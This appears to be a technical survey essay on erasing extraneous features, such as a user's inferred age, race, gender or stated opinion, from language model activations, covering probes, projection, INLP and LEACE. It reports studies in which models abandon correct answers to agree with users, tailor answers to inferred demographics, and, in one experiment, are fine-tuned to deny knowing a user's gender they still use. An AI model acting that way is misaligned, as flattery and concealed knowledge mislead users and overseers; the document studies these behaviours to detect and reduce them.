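# Removing Extraneous Features from Language Model Internals, and Why Localised Removal Is Difficult

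## What an extraneous feature is and what removing it would mean

A large language model produces its answer from everything in its input, including material that has no bearing on the question. Its answer may therefore change depending on who the user seems to be or what the user already thinks. One proposed remedy from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is to find where the model represents the unwanted information and delete it while the model runs. This idea grew out of earlier work on erasing attributes such as gender from the vectors that represent words and sentences.

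An *extraneous feature* is information in a language model's input or internal computations that should not affect the answer to the question at hand. For example, suppose a plain prompt is "What is 18 − 12?" and a loaded prompt is "I am ten years old. I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What is 18 − 12?" The loaded prompt adds the user's age and opinion, which are extraneous because the correct answer to both prompts is 6.

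Researchers build their test prompts in much the same way. The sum comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which studies models that agree with a user's false arithmetic. The sentence about age follows a template that *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce 18 identities, from "teenager" to "PhD".

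A current model is unlikely to get a sum this easy wrong, so the experiments use harder questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, differed by up to 3.8% depending on the stated identity. Stated opinions can have a much larger effect. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models difficult multiple-choice questions with an added sentence such as "I believe the answer is" followed by one of the options. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's option 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so these rates measure how readily a model changes its answer, not how often it errs.

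### Extraneous to what?

Whether a feature is extraneous depends on the task. If the ten-year-old asks for a film to watch tonight, a model that ignores the age does a bad job. Zhang and colleagues test identity terms by asking whether removing the term would change the information needed to answer. Removing the age would change it for the film request but not for the subtraction. Even with the subtraction, age may reasonably affect the wording of an explanation, but it must not affect the answer, 6.

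The cue can also be much less obvious than a stated age. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give the example of someone who asks what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests an American, for whom the answer is brown; "colour" suggests a black and white ball. Implicit personalization is their name for this process, in which a model infers the user's background from how a question is put and tailors the answer to fit. They define it causally. Write B for the background and Y for the model's answer. Personalization occurs if

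P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

for some pair of backgrounds b₀ and b₁, where "do" means setting the background by intervention while the meaning of the question stays fixed. The inequality describes what a model does. It leaves open whether the model ought to do it, and Jin and colleagues treat that as a separate moral question, with the football as a welcome case and worse essays for speakers of non-standard English as an unwelcome one.

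Opinions fit the definition less neatly than ages do, because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence for the right answer. The model can work out 18 − 12 itself, so the user's belief about it adds practically no evidence, but a user's belief that a meeting has moved to Thursday may be the only evidence there is. Shapira and colleagues argue on these grounds that deference to a user is an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in light of new information. In their experiments, models deferred more often to a professor or a textbook than to the user's own unsupported view. If they are right, only the influence an opinion has beyond its value as evidence is extraneous, and an edit that deletes the opinion altogether removes too much.

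### Where the information sits in a model

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to several thousand entries. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector:

new vector = old vector + what the layer adds

This running vector, one for each token, is the *residual stream*. Below, an *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it without replacing it, so information that enters early tends to stay available to later layers unless something cancels it.

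Most of the computation in a layer handles each token separately. The exceptions are the *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the loaded prompt, "ten" comes near the beginning and the model produces its answer at the end, so the age can reach the answer only through attention heads, possibly in several hops. Halfway through the layers, the positions of "ten", "old" and the final question mark may all hold a trace of the user's age. A *localised removal*, meaning an edit confined to a few layers, heads, token positions or directions, has to reach the copies that affect the answer.

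### Directions, probes and projection

Many researchers assume that a feature such as age corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v·h gives the amount of the feature in an activation h. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the standard way to find a direction, which is to run the model on prompts from two groups, such as children and adults, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

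Researchers use a *linear probe* to check whether h contains the information. The probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries in h and guesses "child" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The researcher trains it on labelled examples and tests it on new ones. If it does better than chance, the feature is *decodable*. The probe is not part of the model, so its success does not show that the model uses the information.

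Two kinds of edit recur throughout this literature. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, h' = h + αv, to push the model's behaviour one way or the other. *Projection* takes away whatever the activation has along the direction:

h' = h − (v·h)v

A two-dimensional example shows how projection works. Let the age direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an adult's prompt gives the activation (2, 1). Then v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and projection yields (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the same question from a child gives (3.8, 3.4). Then v·h = 5, and projection yields (3.8, 3.4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is again (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along v, so they are identical after the edit. Real activations do not differ this neatly along one direction, and the theory of linear erasure covers how much such an edit can guarantee.

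A variant moves both groups to the midpoint between them instead of to zero. In the example, the midpoint between 2 and 5 is 3.5, so both activations end up at (2.9, 2.2). Karvonen and Marks preferred this *affine* edit because plain projection damaged some models, including Gemma-3, so badly that they stopped giving valid outputs. The later layers may almost never have received activations with a value of zero along v.

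Projecting out a direction also weakens features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the model marks subtraction problems along u = (1, 0), which has a dot product of 0.6 with v. Projecting out v turns one unit of u into (0.64, −0.48). The component along u available to a later layer falls from 1 to 0.64, so an edit aimed at age has weakened the signal for subtraction by 36%.

Overlap of this kind is probably common, because models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, where it increased as each feature became rarer in the data. One such network fitted five features into two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon. Projecting out any one of the five leaves the other four on a single line, where they are much harder to tell apart. A large model has far more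 dimensions, but it also has far more features to store.

### Three things removal could achieve

People who talk about removing a feature may have any of three goals: to make the feature no longer decodable, to stop it from affecting the answer, or mainly to preserve everything else in the model. An edit can meet one of these goals and miss the others, as the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 will show.

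Suppose an engineer projects the opinion out of the final token's activation at layer 10, and a probe there can no longer detect it. Two layers later, an attention head copies the opinion from the tokens where the user typed it, and the model answers 5. The opinion has still affected the answer, despite being removed where the engineer looked. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that something similar happens in practice, where probes at later layers can often recover a property that an edit removed at an earlier one.

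Now suppose the engineer switches off the heads that carry the opinion forward. The model answers 6. A probe on the early tokens can still easily find the user's 5, but the model no longer uses it to produce the answer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) documented a real case of unused information in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they deleted that information from the activations, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%.

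The crudest edit sets the whole activation to zero. Neither the opinion nor the subtraction problem can then be decoded or have any effect at that point. Elazar and colleagues came close to this unintentionally. To remove the grammatical role of each word, they had to project out 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. Most of the damage therefore came from how much was removed, so the drop doesn't show that grammatical roles matter enormously.

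Each goal therefore needs its own test. Probes test whether the feature can still be decoded, and pairs of prompts like the plain and loaded ones test its effect on the answer. Whether everything else survives is harder to test because nobody can list everything else, so researchers settle for a general benchmark or a handful of other features. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured the first and third using probes that had played no part in the edit. It scored each edit on *completeness*, how thoroughly it transforms the target property, and *selectivity*, how little it disturbs a property it was supposed to leave alone. Every method tested showed a trade-off between the two. The evidence covers only BERT and a single grammatical task with two properties, so it gives reason to expect a trade-off in larger models but doesn't show how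 large it would be.

Decodability itself hardly matters to a user who wants the right answer to a sum. It matters to engineers because an opinion that no later part of the model can recover cannot influence the answer. An edit guarantees this only if it reaches every copy of the opinion and if later layers can extract no more than the probes can.

### Why not just edit the prompt?

Deleting the first two sentences of the loaded prompt is a much easier solution. Zhang and colleagues automated roughly this for identities. Their system finds the identity terms, checks whether each is relevant, and rewrites the question without the irrelevant ones. This reduced differences between identities by 77% on average. When users state outright who they are, there seems to be little reason to start by operating on activations.

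Users often don't say which group they belong to. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote conversations that hint at the user's group without naming it, by mentioning Kwanzaa, using the slang "no cap" or asking about playground games, and then request five films. All five models they tested changed their recommendations when the cues suggested a child or a Black user, but none did when the cues suggested a White user. The conversations were synthetic and had a cue in every user turn, so ordinary chats may well produce weaker effects.

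Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, appended the same factual questions to 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and compared the answers across groups. In some subject areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. These differences were statistically significant, but with thousands of conversations even a small shift can be significant. The largest average gap in recommended salaries was a little over $400. Some of the users may also have mentioned their identity openly. The study is better evidence that ordinary conversation reveals users' identity to models than that this has large consequences.

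Removing such cues from a request can remove its substance. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised résumés that placed the candidate in an alumni network of either Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, or Emory University. Models inferred race from the college, and their hiring decisions shifted. An employer can remove the name from a résumé, but removing the education as well would leave little to judge the candidate on. Similarly, it is hard to rewrite a question about playground games without mentioning the playground.

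An edit inside the model can in principle avoid this problem by removing only the inference about race and leaving the college in place. Making the edit requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial systems generally lack. The edit also applies to every request until it is switched off, so a child who moves from asking about sums to asking about films gets a worse answer about films if the edit is still on.

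Removing a feature with a single edit relies on the substantial assumption that a name, a college and a turn of phrase all move the activations in much the same direction. Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence for this. They computed their race directions from a separate set of synthetic prompts, and the edit still reduced the bias caused by college affiliations. Whether the same holds for spelling, slang and playground games depends on how a model represents what it has inferred about its user.

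## Probing studies: how user identity and opinion are spread through a model

Researchers have mostly used linear probes to study how a model represents what it infers about its user. Their results are easier to follow once you know how a cue gets from the user's message to the answer.

### How one cue spreads

Suppose the ten-year-old writes, "At recess Sam and I worked out that 18 − 12 = 5. What is 18 − 12?" The word "recess" hints at the child's age without stating it, and the "5" is the child's opinion about the answer.

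In the earliest layers, the hint exists only at the token "recess", whose vector holds little more than the word itself. Attention heads then copy the hint to later tokens. One head might copy it to the second "18" and another to the final question mark. The copies can differ because each head extracts only part of the vector and writes the result in its own directions.

Later layers combine the clues that have reached a token. "Recess" alone could come from a teacher or a trial lawyer, but "recess" together with an easy subtraction problem suggests a child. The inference "child" may therefore first appear at a token that contained neither clue, and it can lead to further inferences, such as that the user wants a short explanation. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. If the reply opens with "Nice work on your homework!", the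 text now includes a hint that the user is a child, in words the user never typed.

Yan and colleagues have indirect evidence for the copying. Their paired conversations all end with the same request for films, word for word, so any difference in activations at the request's last token must have come from earlier turns through attention. They found a difference, and under the strongest cues it was larger in the conversations where the recommendations changed more.

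An edit that removes the user's age can fail because the age is spread across tokens, layers and directions. If an engineer removes it only at the final question mark, a copy remains at the second "18". Removing it from every token at layer 10 may not work either, because the next few layers may infer it again from "recess" and the sum. The direction computed from prompts about playgrounds may also differ from the one that slang produces, so removing one may leave the other.

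Spread across proxies is different because the model may not represent age at all. Suppose a model gives simpler answers to anyone who mentions school, including teachers. Children will get simpler answers more often than adults, but the model has not inferred their age, so there is no such inference for an engineer to delete.

### Identity in artificial conversations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's apparent assumptions about its user. They generated 13,900 conversations by having language models role-play users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then appended an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B's activations at the last token. The best probes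 reached 94% to 98% accuracy on held-out conversations. Accuracy was generally higher in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw words.

The unfinished sentence prompts the model to infer the user's age, so a probe at that point may detect more than the model infers while answering a question about something else. The researchers partly addressed this objection by training a second set of probes on the last token of the user's final message, with nothing appended. These probes still reached 91% to 96%, so the attributes were readable at two different tokens.

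Chen and colleagues tested the probe directions from both tokens by adding each to the activations in ten middle and late layers, to make the model treat the user as, say, an older adult. On 30 test questions per attribute, the directions from the user's message changed the answers as intended 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 80% to 93% for the directions from the slightly more accurate probes. The gap is only one to four questions per attribute, but it favours the user-message probes for all four attributes. The probe that predicts an attribute most accurately is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing how the model responds to that attribute.

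In one case, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low. Pushing activations along this direction can therefore affect an answer, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the direction contributes without that intervention.

A model can also represent the user's gender when nothing in the conversation reveals it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions, such as how much iron the user needs each day. The answers always suited a woman in one version and a man in the other. Further examples trained both versions to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers then gave a smaller model ordinary exchanges, such as one about desk posture,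 and had it guess the user's gender.

From the text alone, the guesser was right 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. Two kinds of readout from the activations improved its accuracy. The *logit lens* runs an intermediate activation through the model's final output step to show which words the model would favour at that point. Seeing those words raised the guesser's accuracy to 68.2%. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Seeing descriptions of the active entries raised accuracy to 85.4%. The same readouts from the original Gemma gave no improvement.

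The two readouts did about as well, at 66% and 87%, on prompts that demanded the user's gender outright, even though the model often refused to reveal it. Asking a model whether it knows the user's gender is therefore a poor test of whether an edit has removed that information. Here the information came from the weights, so an edit to the tokens that carry cues about gender would have had nothing to remove. The setting is artificial because Cywiński and colleagues trained the model to treat every user as the same gender. A model that has to infer gender from a few remarks may well represent it more weakly.

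### Identity in real conversations, and its proxies

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated the probing on real people's conversations with chatbots, including the 8,011 that Kearney and colleagues had used. They scored probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by macro F1, which averages performance over all groups so that a probe can't score well by always naming the most common one. The probes peaked at around 40 out of 100 when choosing among all the groups in the data, and at around 70 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50.

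Kimi K2.6, a more capable model, did not do much better when the researchers asked it to read the conversations and guess seven attributes of each user. It beat the strategy of always naming the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

These scores come from different models and measures than TalkTuner's, so the size of the drop means little. A drop is unsurprising, though, because Chen and colleagues told the role-playing model to make sure each conversation reflected the user's gender, and real people get no such instruction. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, also found strong inference of identity, but from stereotypical cues.

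A model can give different users different answers even when probe scores are low. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the real conversations. Where a model's recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342, with a maximum of $883. Recommendations in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000.

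To explain those differences, they fitted regressions on the users' demographics and features of the conversations, such as emotion, readability and topic. Topic was generally the best predictor. On a second set of 26,521 conversations, the regression for Llama accounted for 77.5% of the variation in recommended salaries. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Younger users discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they receive slightly lower recommendations on average. Similarly, users in Europe and the Americas talk about pets more, and conversations about pets made the models more likely to advise seeing a doctor.

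I would not take this to mean that topic explains away the demographic differences.

 Adding topics to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15%, so most of that small influence remained. A direct comparison for Gemma puts the amounts in perspective:

| Average difference in recommended salary between two users | Same demographic group | Different group |
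|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds roughly $180 to the difference between two conversations, and changing the group adds $25 at most. Most of the difference remains even when the topic and group both match, so it must come from something else in the text or from finer distinctions within a topic.

Deleting a direction for age or gender would leave the effect of topic in place. An engineer could remove information about the topic instead, since an earlier chat about luxury travel is extraneous when the user asks what salary to request. But the model would need that information if the user went back to planning the trip.

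*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how models respond to different signals of the same identity, and concludes that the signals are not interchangeable. Dialect differed most from the others. On this view, an apparent effect of race is better described as a response to a particular name or way of speaking.

That evidence concerns behaviour, but Yan and colleagues found a parallel in the model's activations. They could reconstruct the effect of two combined cues fairly well from single-cue activations in the same conversation (a fit of 0.646), but hardly at all from those in another conversation (0.095). Different cues can still share a component, since Karvonen and Marks's race directions carried over from synthetic prompts to college affiliations. This component may be only a small part of what each cue does to the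 activations.

### Where a stated opinion takes effect

Opinions are easier to study because users state them outright. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven fairly small models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic subjects. Before each question they inserted "I believe the right answer is" and one of the wrong options. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of these answers were ordinary errors, since a model guessing at random among four options would pick the user's option a quarter of the time.

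Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority made little difference, changing any one model's agreement rate by no more than 4.4%. Grammatical person mattered more, with "I believe" producing 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe". The small effect of claimed expertise seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that models defer more to a professor than to an unsupported user. However, they tested newer models, which may be better at weighing a source's authority.

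Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the answer across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Up to about layer 10, neither the correct option nor the user's option stood out. The runs with and without an opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and the user's option dominated from around layer 19.

They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their curves suggest a somewhat different process, because the model never developed a strong preference for the correct option when the prompt contained an opinion. If a late layer overrides a correct answer, deleting the opinion just before that layer should preserve the answer. An edit that late would not help if the opinion had already prevented the correct answer from forming.

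The logit lens detects the user's opinion only once it has become a preference for an answer, so late detection does not mean that the opinion arrives late. The user's chosen letter is in the input from the start, and attention heads may copy it forward well before layer 16.

Wang and colleagues also tested causation by *activation patching*, replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Moving an activation from the plain run into the opinion run reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. In Llama, they patched layer 32, where they located the largest divergence between the runs, although elsewhere they place the peak around layer 23. Layer 32 is the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so patching it replaces a nearly finished answer and shows little about where the opinion began to affect that answer.

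The claim that models do not encode expertise internally is also too strong. The evidence is a plot of layer-32 activations along the axes of greatest variation, in which beginners, intermediates and experts overlapped. A probe might still easily separate the three groups along another axis, and the word "professor" is certainly present in the early layers. The overlap suggests only that expertise has little effect on the activations by the time the model answers.

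In a similar comparison, the average activations for first-person and third-person experts were almost perpendicular. An edit computed from "I believe" prompts could therefore miss much of the effect of "they believe" prompts.

### Opinions in the model's own reasoning

Wang and colleagues had models answer with a single letter. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a user's opinion more chances to spread. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) studied four such models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school science questions. They kept only questions that a model could usually answer correctly without pressure. A bare "I think it's X" did not reliably sway these models, so the researchers wrote longer conversations in which the user shares doubts or a personal story before suggesting a wrong answer.

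To find where a model commits itself, they cut its reasoning off at each sentence and had it finish the problem 20 times from there. The importance of sentence k is

importance(k) = accuracy when continuing from just before k − accuracy when continuing from just after k

Suppose 16 of 20 continuations that start just before a sentence reach the right answer, but only 4 of 20 that start just after it do. The sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a *sycophantic anchor*.

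In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, for four sentences. The fifth sentence mentions the village and leans towards tidal waves, and the odds shift to favour the user's answer. For the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic chains contained at least one high-importance sentence, compared with 13% of the correct ones.

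Probes gave similar results. Chance accuracy was 50%, and the probes predicted sycophancy with 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73% to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. This conclusion fits the Llama-based model well, because probe accuracy at the end of the prompt was only 55%, but it fits the smallest model less well, because accuracy there was already 68%.

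Some of what the probes detect can also be detected from the text alone. For the Llama-based model, probes outperformed a classifier that saw only the words by 15.2%. For Falcon-H1R, a hybrid model that keeps part of its memory outside the residual stream, the word-based classifier outperformed the probes by 8.7%. The researchers suspect that the relevant information is in that other memory, but they did not probe it.

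The written sentence is the larger problem for removal. Once the model has written that it leans towards tidal waves, editing the user's tokens is no longer enough, because the opinion is now also in tokens the model produced. The edit has to take effect before that sentence or continue through the whole chain.

### What a probe score can establish

All these results depend on how the researchers tested their probes. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) show in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* how easily a probe can seem to work. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, then challenged every answer with one of four scripted replies. One reply was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the others, the user claimed expertise, expressed distress, or said that everyone else disagreed.

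When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. Plain doubt was the most effective challenge for Qwen (49.7%, against 37.7% for distress), while distress was the most effective for Llama (52.4%, against 37.8% for plain doubt).

They then looked for a direction that predicts whether the model is about to give in. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last token before the second answer. For each question on which the model had given in to some challenges and resisted others, they took the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, then averaged these differences over questions. They scored the direction by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Before the test, they set 0.70 as the minimum score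 for a usable direction.

In a pilot on Qwen with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81. But each activation consists of 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers and so few cases some direction will separate almost any two groups, including groups drawn at random. A fair test needs new cases. It also needs new questions, because the four challenges to one answer share nearly the whole prompt, and a probe that has seen three of them has practically seen the fourth. When Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, the scores collapsed:

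| Sample | Questions used | AUROC on the same data | AUROC on held-out questions | Threshold from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pilot | 13 | 0.81 | 0.53 | within the shuffled range |
| Qwen, full | 48 | 0.62 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| Llama, full | 40 | 0.71 | 0.548 | 0.581 |

The last column gives the threshold obtained by repeating the procedure with labels shuffled at random within each question. Qwen's direction scores barely above that threshold, and Llama's scores below it. The abstract reports the 0.81 alongside the 0.582, which makes Qwen's drop look steeper than it was, because the 0.81 comes from the pilot and the 0.582 from the full sample.

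In a check on the method, the same procedure scored a perfect 1.000 in both models at distinguishing prompts with a challenge from prompts without one. This test is very easy because the two kinds of prompt differ in length and wording. The result shows that the procedure works on an obvious feature, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure would catch a subtle one.

The probes could easily detect the user's disagreement in the activations but could barely predict the model's response to it. An engineer therefore has a direction to start from when trying to delete the disagreement, but not when trying to delete the model's tendency to give in, at least at that token.

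The study tested only two models, both tiny by current standards, at one token position and with one linear method. The researchers had planned to try an intervention only if a direction passed the 0.70 bar, and none did. They point out that Genadi and colleagues, who did find sycophancy linearly readable, could steer it only through a few attention heads, which suggests that the final token's residual stream may be the wrong place to look. Duszenko and colleagues' low scores at the end of the prompt are consistent with that, since a probe can detect little at that point if the model's answer is determined during writing.

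The same test raises a question about the higher scores at the anchors. Duszenko and colleagues trained and tested on random 80/20 splits. If they split the data by sentence rather than by conversation, sentences from the same chain of thought ended up in both the training and test sets, and the reported accuracy is probably too high.

Even a probe that passes every such check shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied to BERT, addresses this by deleting the information and testing whether the model's behaviour changes.

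The method needs a comparison with random directions. If deleting the feature's directions changes behaviour no more than deleting the same number of random ones, the experiment gives no evidence that the model was using the feature.

The test's reliability depends on how completely the edit removes the feature. If the edit leaves traces that the probe cannot detect but later layers can, the model may still use the feature, and its unchanged behaviour will wrongly suggest that it never did.

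## What linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves

Linear erasure is a family of edits to a model's activations that remove a feature's linear traces. It mathematically guarantees that no linear probe on the edited activations can predict the feature better than a constant guess. The guarantee is exact, but it does not cover nonlinear computation in the model or the many activations that the engineer did not edit.

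### Iterative nullspace projection

Early methods for removing gender from word vectors projected out a direction that researchers had picked by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Much of the gender information survived. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), repeats three steps:

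1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project w out of every activation, so that this classifier gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when no classifier beats guessing.

A small example shows why one round is rarely enough. Suppose each activation has two entries. Children average 1 higher than adults on the first entry and the same as adults on the second. Each entry has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because both rise with the length of the message. A good classifier uses the second entry to cancel this shared variation. It computes the first entry minus 0.75 times the second, which as a unit vector is w = (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out w changes the gap between the group averages from (1, 0) to

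(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

The new gap has length 0.6, which is 60% of the original, so a second classifier can find it. Another round of INLP removes the rest, but it also deletes the only remaining dimension, leaving nothing of the activation.

After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the word vectors most associated with men or women, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing directions learned over ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions lowered it only to 80.7%. The drawback is the number of dimensions removed. To remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, they used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

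In the two-entry example, projecting out the gap between the averages, (1, 0), would have been enough on its own. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on word vectors. One such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### LEACE and the condition for erasure

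*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation.

An equivalent condition is that the *cross-covariance* between activation and feature is zero. Let Z be 1 for children and 0 for adults, and let Xᵢ be the i-th entry of the activation. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ])

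The right-hand side is zero exactly when children have the same average as everyone together, which means that adults have it too.

This prevents any linear probe from doing better than a constant guess. A linear probe gives an activation x the score s = w·x + b, so a group's average score depends only on its average activation. Two groups with the same average activation therefore have the same average score, whatever w and b are. Researchers train probes to minimise a *loss*, a penalty for wrong scores. The standard losses are convex, which means that the average penalty over varied scores is never lower than the penalty at the average score. Suppose the right score for a child is 1 and the probe gives two children 0.3 and 0.7. The squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, with an average of 0.29, whereas scoring both children 0.5 gives an average of only 0.25. The same holds for adults, so the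 probe would do at least as well by giving everyone the common average score.

Many edits meet the condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. An edit of the form x → Px + b turns the cross-covariance c into Pc, so it erases the feature whenever Pc = 0. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of this form that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

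Here μ is the average activation. W *whitens* the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Q keeps only the part that lies along the whitened cross-covariance, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore finds the part of x that correlates with the feature and subtracts it. For a feature with two values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies to

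r(x) = x − c × [c·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c]

In the two-entry example, c points along (1, 0) and the formula becomes

new first entry = μ₁ + 0.75 × (second entry − μ₂)

LEACE leaves the second entry unchanged and replaces the first with the best linear estimate of it from the second, which has the same average for children and adults. The mean squared change is 0.44. Replacing the first entry with its average would also erase age, but the mean squared change would be 1.

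LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP in real models. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing of BERT with 18 grammatical categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed which layers seemed to matter most. With INLP, the damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6, but with LEACE there was little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore have reflected the size of the edit more than BERT's use of grammar.

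### Affine editing and plain projection

LEACE subtracts the average activation μ before projecting, so the average stays the same, whereas plain projection shifts it. The affine edit described earlier, known as *affine concept editing*, avoids much of this shift. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) applied it to models' refusal of harmful requests.

In the earlier example, with values of 5 for the child and 2 for the adult, plain projection makes a mean squared change of (25 + 4) / 2 = 14.5. Moving both to the midpoint, 3.5, makes a mean squared change of 2.25. The difference, 12.25, is 3.5², the squared distance from the average to zero. Belrose and colleagues proved that, in general, any shift of the average adds its squared length to the mean squared change and contributes nothing to erasure.

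The best target is the overall average, which equals the midpoint only when the groups are equally common. If 90% of users are adults, the overall average is 2.3, and moving everyone there gives a mean squared change of 0.81, compared with 2.25 for the midpoint.

Steering with a fixed vector adds the same constant to both groups, so it cannot erase the difference between them. If we add −3 along the age direction, the child goes from 5 to 2 and the adult from 2 to −1, and a retrained probe can tell them apart exactly as well as before. Steering may still change the model's answer, because the later layers are not retrained after the shift.

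### Limits that apply even to linear probes

The proof concerns average loss, not accuracy. Suppose a probe gives children a score of 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, and gives adults −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds. Yet guessing "adult" when the score is positive and "child" when it is negative is right 75% of the time. Ordinary training minimises a convex loss, so it would not find this probe, but a search over thresholds could. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which depends on the ranking of scores, not their averages. In this example AUROC is 0.56, a little above chance.

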